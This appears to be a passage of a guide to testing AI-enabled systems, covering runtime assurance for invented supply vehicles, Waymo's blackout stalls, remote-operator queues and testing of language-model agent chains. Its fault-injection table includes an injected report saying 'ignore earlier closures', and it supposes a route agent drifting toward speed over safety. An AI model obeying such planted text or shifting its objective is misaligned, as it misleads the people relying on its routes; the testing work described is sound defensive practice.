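Runtime assurance is a design that pairs an AI model with a simpler alternative. The AI model performs better on average but sometimes fails badly, while the alternative is less capable but more dependable. A decision module chooses between them while the system is running. For the supply vehicles, the alternative could be a short program that never exceeds 5 metres per second, treats every bush as a rock, and stops if there is no way round. The design would work as follows:

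1. The camera sends each image to the classifier and the monitor.
2. The usual planner and the alternative each work out a command from the classifier's message.
3. The monitor either flags the image as unfamiliar or passes it.
4. The decision module sends the brakes and steering the usual planner's command if the image passed, and the alternative's if it didn't.
5. Once the monitor has passed every image for a set time, the decision module returns control to the usual planner.

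The fallback planner runs all the time, even when the vehicle isn't using its commands, because it would need time to build its list of obstacles if it started only when needed. It still depends on the camera to locate obstacles, so if dust hides a boulder completely, both planners will miss it. The team should also test with the camera covered.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that runtime assurance adds new ways to fail and can make failures harder to diagnose. It lists six things for testers to verify:

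| What to verify | Test on the supply vehicles |
|---|---|
| **The monitor recognises in real time when the model is unreliable** | Show it difficult images while the vehicle's computers are busy, and time each flag |
| **Switching is timely, effective and reliable in both directions** | Force a flag when the vehicle is halfway round a rock, then withdraw it before the vehicle has passed |
| **The alternative performs adequately when the system uses it** | Switch off the usual planner and drive the whole route in dust |
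| **The parts don't interact harmfully** | Run everything together for hours in patchy dust and look for behaviour that repeats |
| **A human backup can cope** | Send a request without warning near the end of a long, quiet shift |
| **Power and cooling are sufficient** | Run both planners and the monitor in a hot vehicle with a clogged air filter and a low battery |

The third test has to take place in dust, where the vehicle will use the alternative, because a perfect run on a clear day would show little. The test also has to cover the whole mission. At 5 metres per second, a 10-kilometre route takes 33 minutes instead of 17, and a battery sized for the faster trip may not last.

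Harmful interactions are hard to predict from tests of the separate parts. Suppose the image blurs when the vehicle drives on a rough track at 10 metres per second. The monitor flags the blur and the vehicle slows down. The image sharpens, so the monitor withdraws its flag, the vehicle speeds up and the blur returns. Each part works as designed, and a test at constant speed would not reveal the cycle.

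Heat can cause a similar problem. If a dust storm clogs the air filter, the computers get hot and slow down, and the classifier's messages arrive late. The vehicle then loses computing power in the same conditions that require the fallback.

### Testing for rapid switching

The fleet's visibility rule, with its 40-metre limit for slowing down and its half-minute above 45 metres before speeding up, already guards against switching back and forth. To test it, the team can feed the vehicle an artificial visibility reading that alternates between 38 and 47 metres:

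| Time at 38 metres | Time at 47 metres | Speed changes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **1 second** | 1 second | None after the first |
| **60 seconds** | 60 seconds | 60 |
| **1 second** | 31 seconds | 225 |

The worst pattern is one that lasts just longer than the waiting time, so the team should choose its test patterns based on that time. Testing only the fast flicker would make the rule appear to work perfectly. One remedy for the slower pattern is to double the waiting time after each switch, up to a limit.

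The rule about finishing a manoeuvre when the label changes doesn't cover changes in the monitor's flag. Suppose the monitor flags every second image of the dust-coated boulder that the classifier labels "bush, 0.96". The label stays "bush" throughout, so the rule doesn't apply, and the vehicle would get a command to steer round the boulder, then a tenth of a second later a command to drive through it. The team could require that a flag stay attached to an obstacle until the vehicle has passed it. To test this, they would inject flags on every second, fifth and tenth message and measure how much room the vehicle leaves.

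A single switch between planners can also be dangerous. If the usual planner's path goes left of a rock and the alternative planner's path goes right, a switch halfway through the manoeuvre could steer the vehicle into the rock. The team should force switches at several points in the manoeuvre, from each planner to the other, and record any jump in the steering command.

### When stopping is not safe

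Many rows of the fleet's response table end with a stop. Stopping reduces the force of a collision, but a stopped vehicle can still be in a bad place. It may be round a blind bend with another vehicle approaching from behind, in a stream bed while the water is rising, or in the way of an ambulance.

A "minimal risk condition" is the state a driverless vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition in the industry standard needs a minimum requirement, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane is not yet safe. Under that standard, a level 4 vehicle must manage without anyone taking over, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks a car that waits for remote help in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

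Testing also needs to cover what a vehicle does after it stops. A test that ended once the car stopped would have missed what went wrong in San Francisco in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

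The supply team should force the vehicle to stop at chosen places on the route, including a bend, a narrow bridge and a junction. At each place, the team should record whether another vehicle can get past and how long the stopped vehicle stays there. Duration matters because a stop that is harmless for ten seconds may be a serious obstruction after 40 minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo was running a driverless taxi service. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests surged,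 and the backlog delayed the answers.

The company and the city later gave their accounts to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Waymo (2026) filed its answers on 30 January. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

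| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **Noon** | Some signals are already dark. Waymo reports no notable problems at them for several hours. |
| **2:20 p.m.** | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| **About 3 p.m.** | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| **About 5 p.m.** | Confirmation requests rise far above normal. |
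| **5:14 p.m.** | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stalled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| **5:55 p.m.** | Waymo suspends its service. |
| **6 to 8 p.m.** | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day. |

Reports peaked after the suspension because cars that were already stuck still had to get off the streets. A team that plans to withdraw its fleet in an emergency should therefore measure how long both the decision and the withdrawal take.

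Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars.

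The number of stops is a rough measure of the harm. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which represents drivers who compete with Waymo, objects that the count excludes stops shorter than two minutes, which can also block a junction. Both are right. Judging the harm better would require knowing how long the cars stood in traffic, and that figure is missing.

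The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many other incidents because its staff were too busy to write reports. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders had to move a car, while the city counts at least four.

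Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A test that loads only the hotline or only the queue of requests from cars would miss this effect.

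Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's later account fits Koopman's view better. But the company has not published the number of requests, the response times or the number of cars that waited at dark signals, so outsiders can't check how much of the disruption the backlog caused.

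### Fifty vehicles and three operators

The invented fleet shows how a fallback that works for every vehicle can fail for all of them together. The fleet has three remote operators, and each takes two minutes to deal with a request. A vehicle that sends a request when nobody else needs help gets its answer in two minutes. If several vehicles send requests at once, the operators answer three every two minutes:

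| Vehicles sending requests at once | Average wait for an answer | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **10** | 4.4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| **30** | 11 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **50** | 17.7 minutes | 34 minutes |

Suppose each vehicle must get an answer from an operator within five minutes. All 50 vehicles pass when the team tests them one at a time, but only six get an answer in time when all 50 stop in the same storm. Repeating the single-vehicle test wouldn't reveal the shortage of operators, because one vehicle never needs more than one operator.

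Average workload is just as misleading. Even if each of the monitor's 67 weekly alarms led to a request, the operators would spend a total of a little over two hours a week answering them. A manager might reasonably conclude from that figure that three operators were too many.

In a long storm, vehicles that have received an answer drive on and soon need help again. If there are N vehicles and c operators, each request takes s minutes, and a vehicle drives for Z minutes on average between an answer and its next request, then the average wait R is at least

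R = N × s / c − Z

and never less than s. For this fleet, N × s / c is 33.3 minutes. If each vehicle needs help once a day, the formula gives a negative number and the wait stays close to two minutes. If each needs help after 20 minutes of driving, the average wait is at least 13.3 minutes, and after five minutes of driving it is at least 28.3.

The wait therefore changes little until vehicles need help about every half hour, then rises by a minute for each minute that Z falls. A threshold like this may explain why Waymo's cars coped with dark signals for hours before the delays began around 5 p.m. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. The invented fleet has one for every 17. But not all of Waymo's cars are on the road at once, and the calculation also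 requires the time per request, which Waymo doesn't give.

The order in which operators answer also matters. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that operators may need to free particular cars first. If the 50 supply vehicles are in a line on a narrow track and the front one is last in the queue for an operator, the first 49 answers go to vehicles that can't move. Answering the front vehicle first means the line can start moving after two minutes.

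The team doesn't need 50 real vehicles to test this. It can connect three real vehicles and 47 simulated ones to the real operators and their usual software, then:

- increase the rate of requests until answers take longer than five minutes, and record that rate
- send all 50 requests at once, with the front vehicle's last
- have "emergency services" call the operators during the surge
- cut the network, so that no answers arrive at all

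The last test would expose another gap in the fleet's response table, which has no row for an operator who doesn't answer. A vehicle that followed the table would wait indefinitely. The table needs a row for this case, with a time limit and a safer place that the vehicle can reach without help.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Under the formula, a company can shorten the wait with more operators, quicker answers, fewer vehicles on the road or fewer requests from each vehicle. Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and its cars then need less confirmation at dark signals. A Waymo director said at the March hearing that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also set up an alarm for surges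 in requests, trained more hotline staff and began sorting problems by urgency. It declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of operators to vehicles, or when it would add capacity.

When a car no longer sends a request to remote staff, it also loses their check on its decision. This matters little if the staff nearly always confirmed what the car was going to do, but if they sometimes prevented a mistake, the cars now make it. A tester could find out by comparing the staff's answers to recorded requests with what each car would have done without an answer. Waymo's public accounts don't include such a comparison.

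The change also applies only to dark signals. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The day before, California had ordered the company off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Five days after the floods, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before more storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). This is like holding supply vehicles back from a dust storm. Pausing early avoids the surge in requests, but only if someone sees the problem coming, which nobody does with a substation fire.

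California's rules for driverless vehicles, adopted in April 2026, include time limits that a tester can measure. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area electronically, companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A fair test would place the call during a surge in calls, because a company could easily meet the 30-second limit when few are coming in.

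Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or railway tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at the same time. These details would be useful in any team's own test records. But the definition covers only vehicles in a traffic lane that someone has to retrieve or drive away. In over 96% of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout, the car eventually drove on, so those stops wouldn't count, however long they lasted.

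In September 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) dealt with permits, exemptions and airports and left the proceeding open. San Francisco had asked for mandatory emergency plans, tested in joint exercises with the city. For a real fleet, such exercises would be the closest thing to the 50-vehicle test.

### Testing people as downstream components

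Having enough operators doesn't help if they give wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. But the car had detected its uncertainty, stopped in time and sent a sensible question, and the employee's wrong answer led it to pass the bus illegally.

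Seven companies assured US Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the senator's office, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. A vehicle can reject "go ahead" if its sensors detect a wall, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer about what an object is, because it asked when it couldn't identify the object itself. The supply team should inject wrong answers from operators, just as it injects wrong messages from the classifier, and count how many the vehicle follows.

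The team could have two operators check each answer that would let a vehicle proceed. Both operators look at the same dusty picture and may make the same mistake, so the team has to measure how often both miss a hazard. If each missed 5% of hazards independently, both would miss only one in 400. Double-checking also doubles the operators' work, so if all 50 vehicles sent requests at once, the last would wait 68 minutes instead of 34.

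Tests of the operators should check whether they notice a warning, understand it and have time to act on it. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), a perspective article on how to design for AI's weaknesses, gives Tempe as an example of failure at the first step. Uber's designers had decided not to alert the operator when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and the car couldn't detect that she was distracted. To test whether operators notice warnings, the team sends them at unpredictable times during a normal shift and records how many are missed, because operators who know that a test is about to start will be more alert than usual.

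To test whether operators understand a warning, the team can freeze the screen after it appears and ask them what is uncertain. An operator who sees "rock 0.48, bush 0.45" should be able to explain that the classifier has not determined whether the object is solid. Some may instead read it as "probably a rock", or think that the vehicle has detected two objects.

The time available depends partly on the connection. Companies told the senator that their one-way delays averaged between about 80 and 300 milliseconds, which is tiny compared with a queue of several minutes. But the picture also goes out of date while the operator thinks. An operator might receive an image of an empty track, think for a minute and answer "go ahead" after a person has stepped in front of the vehicle. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator's office that its vehicles wouldn't act on outdated guidance that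 conflicts with reality. The supply team can test whether its own vehicles do the same by moving a dummy into the path after the vehicle sends the image and before the answer arrives.

### Trusting the display too much or too little

Operators can trust the classifier too much and accept its wrong results, or trust it too little and reject its correct ones. The team needs to measure how often each happens, as it does for the monitor's missed detections and false alarms.

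Showing the classifier's confidence may improve both numbers. The team can test this by showing some operators only the type and others the type and confidence. The cases must include confident mistakes, because a trial without them would make the display with confidence look better than it is. For the half-hidden object at dusk, seeing "rock 0.48, bush 0.45" should make operators more careful. For the dust-coated boulder, seeing "bush, 0.96" may make them less careful than if they had seen only "bush".

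Such a trial needs more cases than a team might expect. Suppose operators catch 12 of 20 wrong results (60%) with the plain display and 16 of 20 (80%) with the other. That difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 60% to 80%, the team would need about 80 wrong results for each display. It would need more if a few operators judged all of them, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

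The way a system divides work between people and AI can matter as much as the display. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a mined area. A drone scanned the road ahead, a person or an AI model classified it as clear or not, and then the person or the AI chose the route. The AI was faster than the person but less consistent, and its performance varied greatly between types of terrain.

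They compared several ways of sharing the work. In one, the person and the AI each classified the terrain that suited them. In another, the AI passed its low-confidence cases to the person. In a third, the person classified and the AI stepped in only if it disagreed and was at least 10 percentage points more confident. They measured travel time, classification errors and the number of mines the vehicle hit.

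Combinations of a person and an AI did not always perform somewhere between the person alone and the AI alone, so testing the two separately would not have predicted the results. How the two were arranged, the environment, and the interaction between arrangement and environment all had statistically significant effects. Making the map larger while keeping the same density of mines greatly changed how some arrangements compared with the others.

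The people in this study were also simulated and followed fixed rules. In one arrangement, the person's trust in the AI grew with each correct decision and dropped after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators may get tired, copy one another or stop reading the screen, so the study can't identify the best arrangement for a real team. But it gives the supply team a reason to retest its operators and vehicles together whenever the fleet moves to a longer route, even if the classifier, the planner and the staff haven't changed.

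## Testing systems built on language models and agents

The fleet's classifier can report only four obstacle types, so the team could write a response for nearly every message it might send. A language model returns free text, so no table can list every possible output. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a search engine or a map service and often with a memory of earlier work. The Pentagon's operational test manual leaves out generative AI, but the Pentagon is already adopting agents. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

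Suppose the invented fleet also uses three agents to plan convoy routes. A reader turns patrol reports into notes, a summariser condenses the notes into a briefing, and a router uses the briefing to choose a road. A patrol reports water across the north road and says it couldn't see whether vehicles can get through. The reader writes "north road possibly closed". The summariser writes "north road closed". The router then sends the convoy along the 30-kilometre south road instead of the 10-kilometre north road, so the trip takes 50 minutes instead of 17.

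If the north road turns out to be flooded, the router's choice was correct, and a test that checks only the final decision will pass. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, call this a false positive because the agents reached a correct answer through a faulty process and might not reach one next time. They recommend testing the process and the handoffs between agents as well as the result.

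### What counts as unseen

The classifier's developers could look through their images and see that none showed dust. A language model is trained on an enormous range of text that its developer seldom publishes, so the team can't show that a given patrol report is unlike anything in it. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new material and keeping it private. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 multiple-choice questions. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote a collection of fictional finance and insurance documents, so every fact could be traced to its source. Material like this is certain to contain new facts, but the model's training data may still include similar tasks.

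The team can still list factors and look for missing combinations, as it did for light, surface and weather. For patrol reports, the factors might be the report's age, how sure the patrol was, and whether other sources agree. But an agent also chooses some of its own inputs. If the router consults the map service only when a report is vague, a test comparing vague reports with clear ones can't show whether the vagueness or the map service changed the result.

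The interface between two agents is also harder to specify because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it is whatever text one agent generates at run time and the next interprets. A program can check that the briefing arrived and has the right headings, but not whether "closed" in the briefing means what the patrol meant by it.

### Four signals of doubt

A team can try to measure a language model's uncertainty in four ways:

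| Signal | How to get it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence** | Ask the model for a number | Often too high, and sensitive to how the question is worded |
| **Agreement** | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Costs several runs, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
| **Token probabilities** | Read the probability the model gave each word or part of a word | Many commercial models don't provide them |
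| **Refusal** | Count answers such as "I don't know" | Models also refuse for other reasons |

Token probabilities partly measure the choice of words. A model may split probability between "closed" and "shut", although both mean the same thing for the road. Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids this problem if the team groups the answers by meaning, but actions are difficult to group. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that two different database queries may return the same result, while identical tool calls may return different results once the environment has changed. Agreement also can't recover uncertainty that an earlier agent removed. If the team runs the router ten times on the briefing "north road closed", the router will probably choose the south road every time.

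Almost any model can state its confidence, so most recent studies measure stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and the chance that it was right. Their Brier score covers only the chosen answer, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. Guessing among four options and stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, which is what a model would score if it always claimed certainty and was wrong 37% of the time. It was one of the newer models, so a team can't assume that an update will improve calibration.

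Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. On Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average but was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol appeared well calibrated, with the same stated confidence and 97% accuracy. On Sánchez's harder document questions, however, GPT-5.6-sol was right 83% of the time when given only relevant documents and 79% when irrelevant ones were added. Sánchez writes that models in this test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The 83% and 79% figures are approximate because an audit found that several of Sánchez's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader treats answers.

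How an agent worked may be more informative than the number it gives. Sánchez limited how long each agent could search. When the collection included irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol used up its search budget on about a fifth of its questions and had to answer anyway. It got 44% of those right, compared with 88% of the rest. The fleet's team should therefore record whether an agent finished its search or ran out of time.

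A model's stated confidence can also help rank its answers, even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It then stated its odds for each and attempted 87 of them. The odds separated successes from failures moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.714. A team could use such odds to decide which answers to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

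*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, when judging texts, newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models give verdicts more consistent with their stated confidence than older ones did. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so the team still has to compare its stated confidence with whether its verdicts are correct.

### Confidence during a long task

An agent may take dozens of steps, and confidence in each step doesn't determine confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right, and its 95% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. If its errors are independent, it will succeed about 36% of the time. If they always occur together, so that a run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it will succeed 95% of the time.

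Lin and colleagues measured this with agents doing simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without an error. In fact, 62% did. They also asked the agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, and compared these forecasts with a simple statistical model that used only the number of steps taken so far:

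| Model | AUROC of the agent's forecast | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step count did well because failing runs tend to last longer. Llama's forecasts were worse than random. Both models are small, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions by searching for facts, its forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count did, although they were too high at every step.

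Averaging over a run can hide large errors. Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. On average, its first mistake came about a third of the way through a run, when it stated about 86% confidence in its action. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded. The fleet's team should ask for a forecast at fixed points in a task, calculate the gap separately for each point, and check whether the forecast does better than counting steps.

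### Declining to answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Some others are maths and science problems with the facts before the final question deleted. A response counted as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

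Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers. In the fleet, the next agent receives only the final text, so doubt that stays in the reasoning is lost. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, instructions describing when not to answer increased abstention without causing many needless refusals.

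The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. ffrench-Constant and colleagues provide indirect evidence about newer ones. Fifty of their questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The better models usually stated a probability of 25%, which is correct for a guess among four options. But this test was easier, because the prompt asked for a probability and the questions were obviously unanswerable, whereas a missing date in a patrol report is much less obvious.

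The same study shows why refusals are a poor measure of doubt. Most were responses to questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those refusals were on copyright grounds. The fleet's team should therefore sort refusals by their stated reason. To test abstention directly, the team can delete the date from a patrol report and ask whether the road is open now.

### How doubt gets lost between agents

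*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an uncertain decision comes to look certain. An agent may be almost evenly split between two roads, but the tool it calls accepts only one. It sends the same command it would have sent if it had been sure, so the next agent cannot detect the uncertainty. Passing an uncertainty signal along with the decision reduced later overconfidence in every model tested.

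They argue that a single number is not enough, because it doesn't show why a decision is doubtful or what would resolve the doubt. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state instead. Teams that use commercial models usually can't access that state, but they can add a short reason, such as "patrol could not see the far side". But *LProp* (2026) points out that detailed descriptions of uncertainty give every later step more text to process.

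Language models can lose warnings that information is uncertain, even without an attack or unusual fault. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) reports an audit in which ordinary summarisers lost the meaning of an "unverified" mark in 10 to 13% of their outputs, and models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36 to 90%.

A check on the final output may come too late to catch errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains of agents that analysed financial information and passed only text from one agent to the next. With a check at the end, 58.4% of errors survived, compared with 60.7% without it. By then, earlier agents had turned checkable facts into confident prose and lost the information needed to check them.

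Agents can also add doubt to clear inputs. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, a 2026 study, a three-agent chain's verdicts on the truth of claims clustered around the middle of the scale, while a single agent given the same balanced set of inputs spread its verdicts more widely. The fleet's agents might turn both "open" and "closed" into "possibly closed", so the team has to test them with clear reports as well as doubtful ones.

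### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and asked what these practices take for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How the fleet's agents could break it |
|---|---|
| **Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one** | Two reroutes look alike, but one sends the convoy over a weak bridge |
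| **Testers can specify the inputs in advance** | The router decides which sources to consult |
| **The connected tools and services stay the same** | Someone adds a weather service after the tests |
| **Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process** | A small difference in an early note changes every later step |
| **Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system** | The router's memory fills with old closures while its software stays the same |
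| **The objective stays fixed** | After several late deliveries, the router starts to favour speed over safety |
| **Components behave in combination as they did alone** | The summariser passed its tests on tidy notes and now receives the reader's |
| **A person can supervise the system** | Reroutes arrive faster than an operator can check them |

Some of these assumptions were already doubtful for the image classifier. Memory is a bigger change, because the system can behave differently over time even when its software is frozen. A router that has stored six months of road reports can choose different routes from the one the team tested, even if every version number is the same.

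The review also explains why errors are hard to trace in a chain of agents. An error appears more authoritative each time an agent relays it, and whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Outputs that are valid on their own can also contradict each other. For example, one agent might plan fuel for the north road while another books an escort on the south road.

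Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't support a broad claim such as "the agents plan routes safely". They think testers could support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature:

| Narrower claim | Version for the fleet |
|---|---|
| **The system has a bounded mission** | The agents choose only among roads the team has surveyed |
| **Testers can judge the whole path** | The test detects lost doubt even when the final route is right |
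| **Software enforces critical rules** | A separate program blocks any route over a bridge too weak for the convoy |
| **Testers know how much runs vary** | The same reports lead to the same road in at least 95% of runs |

The rule about bridges is the easiest to test, because an ordinary program can compare two weights regardless of what the agents write. The program can't enforce "avoid unnecessary detours" without a definition of "unnecessary".

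These conclusions come from reading documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews, and classified programs may have methods that the public documents omit. Richard and colleagues inferred how agents strain each assumption from the agents' properties, but didn't test this. They identify human supervision as a problem but don't assess how to fix it, so the fleet's team still needs its own tests with operators.

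### Testing the road closure

The team begins by deciding what the router must do with each kind of information about a road:

| Status | Required action |
|---|---|
| **Confirmed open** | Use the road |
| **Confirmed closed** | Take another road |
| **Possibly closed** | Ask for a second source, wait up to ten minutes, then take another road |
| **No information** | Treat as possibly closed |

Each claim then has its status, source and time of observation attached as separate fields. An ordinary program copies these fields from one agent to the next, so the summariser can't drop them. The text may still contradict them, for example if the briefing reads "closed" and the field reads "possibly closed". The team has to check which one the router follows.

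The team tests each handoff separately. It gives the summariser 200 notes, 50 for each status. Two people who haven't seen the notes read each summary and assign a status. They judge the meaning instead of searching for a word, because "may be impassable" preserves the doubt in "possibly closed". To test the router, the team gives it pairs of briefings that differ only in the south road's status. If the router takes that road immediately in both cases, preserving the doubt in the summary doesn't affect its decision.

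Suppose the reader preserves doubt in 95% of doubtful reports and the summariser in 88%, and the router responds correctly to 90% of doubtful briefings. If they fail independently, the chain handles about 75% of doubtful reports correctly. The team should compare this figure with the result of testing the whole chain. A much lower result would suggest that the agents' own wording causes problems that the separate tests missed.

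**Tests need repeated runs.** If the chain fails to pass on uncertainty in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The team needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team also needs to test many reports, because others may be harder than the one it repeats. Settings that are supposed to make a model deterministic don't remove the need for repetition, since Richard and colleagues cite evidence that outputs can still vary substantially.

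Some of the variation may come from the tools, so the team records the map service's answers and replays them in every run. Any variation that remains comes from the agents. The team needs to measure this remaining variation before it compares two versions of the system. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs.

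**Inject bad tool results.** Fault injection works here much as it did between the classifier and the planner, except that the injected message can be well formed and still mislead:

| Injected result | Required response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The map service reports "open" and the patrol "possibly closed" | Report the conflict and keep the doubt | The agent picks one source and omits the other |
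| The list of closures is empty | "No closures recorded" | "Road confirmed open" |
| The map service doesn't answer | Try again, then report no information | The agent treats silence as an empty list |
| The report is a week old | Give its age and look for a newer one | The agent treats it as current |
| A search returns the summariser's own briefing | Count it as the same source | The agent treats it as confirmation |
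| A report contains the words "ignore earlier closures" | Treat the words as part of the report | The agent obeys them |

The returned-briefing fault is easy to overlook. The router searches for a second source, finds "north road closed" in a database and ends the search, although that statement came from the same patrol that was unsure. The source field should prevent this, and the test checks whether it does.

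To test how the system handles a correction, the team waits until the router has chosen the south road, then injects a new patrol report confirming that the north road is open. It checks whether the briefing, the route and each agent's memory change, and how long that takes. It asks about the road again the next day, because an agent may store both the old and new reports without any way to tell which is valid.

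These tests produce thousands of texts, so the team will probably want to grade them with another language model. Richard and colleagues report that such a grader's verdicts can change when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. The team should have people grade a random sample, and should repeat the automatic grading with reworded instructions to see how many verdicts change.

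### When an agent recognises the test

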